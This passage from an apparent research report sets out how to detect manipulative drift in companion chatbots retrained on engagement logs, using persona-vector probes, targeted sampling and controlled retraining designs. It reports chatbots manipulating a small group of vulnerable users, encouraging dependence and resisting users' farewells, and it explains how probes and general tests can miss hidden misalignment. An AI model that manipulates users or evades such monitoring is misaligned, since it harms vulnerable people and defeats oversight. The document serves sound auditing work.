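The simulated users need checking too. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated simulated messages for distress and delusion without seeing the rest of the conversation. They then compared their ratings with what the simulator was supposed to express. A companion maker could do the same for messages in which a simulated user tries to leave.

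### Tracking a trait inside the model

A developer with access to the weights can also look for drift in the model's internal activity. Persona vectors provide a way to compare two versions:

1. Give both versions the same neutral questions.
2. Average each version's internal activity over its answers.
3. Measure how far each average lies along the persona vector.
4. Subtract the old position from the new one and divide by the usual spread between answers.

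If m is the average position and σ the spread, then

drift = (m_new − m_old) / σ.

Suppose a companion's average position on a possessiveness vector moves from 2.0 to 2.6, and the spread is 0.5. Its drift is the change divided by the spread, or 1.2. If a control model trained for just as long on ordinary conversation moves only from 2.0 to 2.1, its drift is 0.2. The companion's own training data could explain the difference of 1.0.

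Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used this kind of measurement on the models they had trained on wrong answers. They asked 50 neutral questions, measured eight traits and trained matched controls on correct answers. Dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism changed most, and they changed more as the training answers became more wrong. A companion maker could use the same design to measure traits such as neediness and possessiveness.

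Developers can also take the same measurement after every reply in a conversation, as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis. This could reveal a change before users see one. For instance, in OpenAI's experiments with bad advice, the toxic persona feature became more active before the model's answers showed any problem.

Even under good conditions, persona vectors detect only the traits that someone thought to measure. Each vector is also specific to one model, so a company that replaces its base model can't reuse the old measurements. And a vector can detect a trait in training data without predicting how training on that data will affect the model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found similar scores for two sets of false answers, although one set caused more misalignment than the other.

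### Why a probe may fail on a companion

Researchers usually extract these directions while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) also extracted them while models played other personas, and found that the same trait, such as assertiveness, had a different direction depending on the persona. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and coincided with differences in how well probes worked and how steering affected behaviour.

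A probe that detects possessiveness in an assistant may therefore miss it in a girlfriend or a vampire. Some geometry shows how. Suppose that a companion moves a distance s along its own direction for possessiveness, and that the assistant's direction lies at an angle θ to it. A probe built on the assistant registers only

s × cos θ.

At 60 degrees, it registers half of the change. At 90 degrees, it registers nothing, however possessive the companion has become.

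Some directions may not fail in this way. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes to predict which of two tasks a model would choose, and found a direction that tracked the model's preferences as they shifted across a range of prompts and situations. But a preference between tasks is different from possessiveness, so a companion maker would have to test its own probe.

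A platform could check whether a possessiveness probe works for a particular companion by extracting the vector again with the companion's description in the prompt. If adding the vector makes that character more possessive, and the probe separates the character's possessive replies from its easygoing ones, the probe is probably usable. A platform with millions of characters would have to test a sample of them.

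Retraining might also change the vector's direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished model, which suggests that directions can persist through further training. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, leaves open whether a model's map of traits survives fine-tuning. The safest course is to extract the vector from the model before and after retraining and check that both point the same way.

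### When only a few users are affected

A companion could behave well with almost everyone and still manipulate a small group, as the chatbots did in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. Suppose it targets 2% of its users and half of its chats with them are manipulative. The overall rate of manipulative chats is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%.

If a tester reads n random chats, the chance of missing every bad one is 0.99ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, the tester needs

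n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 chats. If the tester samples only the vulnerable users, the chance of a miss is 0.5ⁿ, and five chats are enough.

One bad chat doesn't establish drift, because the old version may have produced bad chats too. Suppose that vulnerable users account for 2% of chats, and that an update raises the share of their chats that are bad from 50% to 60%. If no other chats are bad, the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 43,000 random chats from each version. If it sampled only chats with vulnerable users, it would need about 385 from each version.

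Errors by the judge make random sampling even worse. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless chats, a sample of 299 chats will contain about 15 false alarms and 3 real cases.

It is hard to know which users to sample. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot targeted users who loved red, and a tester looking for people who sounded lonely would have missed them. It would be safer to test many kinds of users and report the results for each separately. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did this for age and found that models encouraged dependence more often with simulated teenagers than with adults.

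### When the problem appears only in familiar settings

Even with the right user, a test can miss drift if it uses the wrong setting. According to a summary by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed that common remedies can hide misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on prompts that resemble the training data.

For a companion, those prompts would look like its users' chats, with a character description, a pet name, some stored memories and perhaps a goodnight at one in the morning. A company that tests the model on factual questions without this context could miss the drift. It should build some test prompts from the same kinds of conversation it trained on, leaving out the actual training examples so that the model can't repeat them.

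### A test that would isolate the effect of the logs

All these methods detect a change without showing that engagement logs caused it. To show that, a developer would have to train copies of one model that differ only in their use of the logs:

| Copy | Training data |
|---|---|
| No logs | Standard fine-tuning data, plus ordinary conversations from elsewhere |
| Shuffled logs | The same standard data, plus the app's chats with their engagement labels randomly reassigned |
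| Real logs | The same standard data and chats, with the real labels |

The extra conversations in the "no logs" copy keep the amount of training equal. Shuffling preserves the chats and the training method but removes any link between a reply and the user's reaction. A gap between the "real logs" and "shuffled logs" copies would therefore measure the effect of users' reactions, and a gap between the "shuffled logs" and "no logs" copies would measure the effect of the chats themselves.

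The developer should keep everything else fixed, including the system prompt, character descriptions and judge. It should run each test once with an empty memory and once with an identical set of stored notes. It should also train each copy several times, since two training runs on the same data can give different results.

The developer would then test the copies in three situations. In neutral chats, users ask plain questions or tell an easygoing study partner about dinner with friends. In farewell chats, users try to end the conversation, as in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. For chats involving distress, the developer can use simulated users like those in the Replika study and real histories like those in DelusionEval.

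The pattern of results would matter as much as their size. If the "real logs" copy is worse only at farewells, it has learned a bad habit, but if it also becomes possessive when a user mentions dinner, its character has changed more generally. Probes of the model's internals during the neutral chats could support that second conclusion, if the developer has checked the probes on each character.

### Why one round is not enough

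The effect of a single round may be too small to detect. In the earlier calculation of how clinginess compounds, one round of retraining raised the share of clingy replies from 5% to 5.95%. A tester would need about 9,000 replies from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. After ten rounds the share was 25%, and about 50 replies from each copy would be enough.

In every round, each copy should talk to its own group of users, and the developer should retrain it only on that group's chats. If the groups shared logs, clingy replies from one copy would enter the others' training data, and the comparison would understate the effect.

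### Which parts exist, and who could do the rest

Researchers have run several parts of this test, but none of these four experiments combined real logs, a matched control, repeated rounds and a measure of coercion. Han and colleagues at Meta came closest on a real product. They trained an assistant with and without a reward for heart reactions, but they covered only one signal and didn't test for coercion. Chai compared a chatbot with and without an engagement reward on real users, but changed only which replies users saw, not the weights. Nie and colleagues at Meta trained fifteen versions but didn't report a parallel copy that never learned from users. Williams and colleagues retrained chatbots over many rounds, but with simulated users.

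Outsiders could already test the first round of fine-tuning. They could train an open model on the conversations Chai published in 2023, using Chai's rule that a reply succeeds if the user keeps writing, and compare it with a second copy trained on shuffled labels. An old chatbot wrote those replies, so the result might not apply to current companions. To test later rounds, outsiders would have to simulate users' reactions, and the result would depend on how often they assumed that users give in to a chatbot's pleas.

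Only a company with a live app can observe those reactions. It would need the weights of every version, the logs with their ratings and return visits, the character descriptions and memories in the model's context, and a record of how the company selected the training examples. The company could run an agreed set of test conversations on each version and give an outside auditor the replies and the internal measurements, so the auditor wouldn't have to read private chats.

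The repeated rounds raise an ethical problem because they expose real users to a copy that the company suspects is becoming manipulative. The company could ask for users' consent, exclude minors and people in crisis, and test each new copy on simulated farewells before releasing it to the group. If a copy starts refusing to let simulated users leave, the company has detected drift and can stop the rounds.
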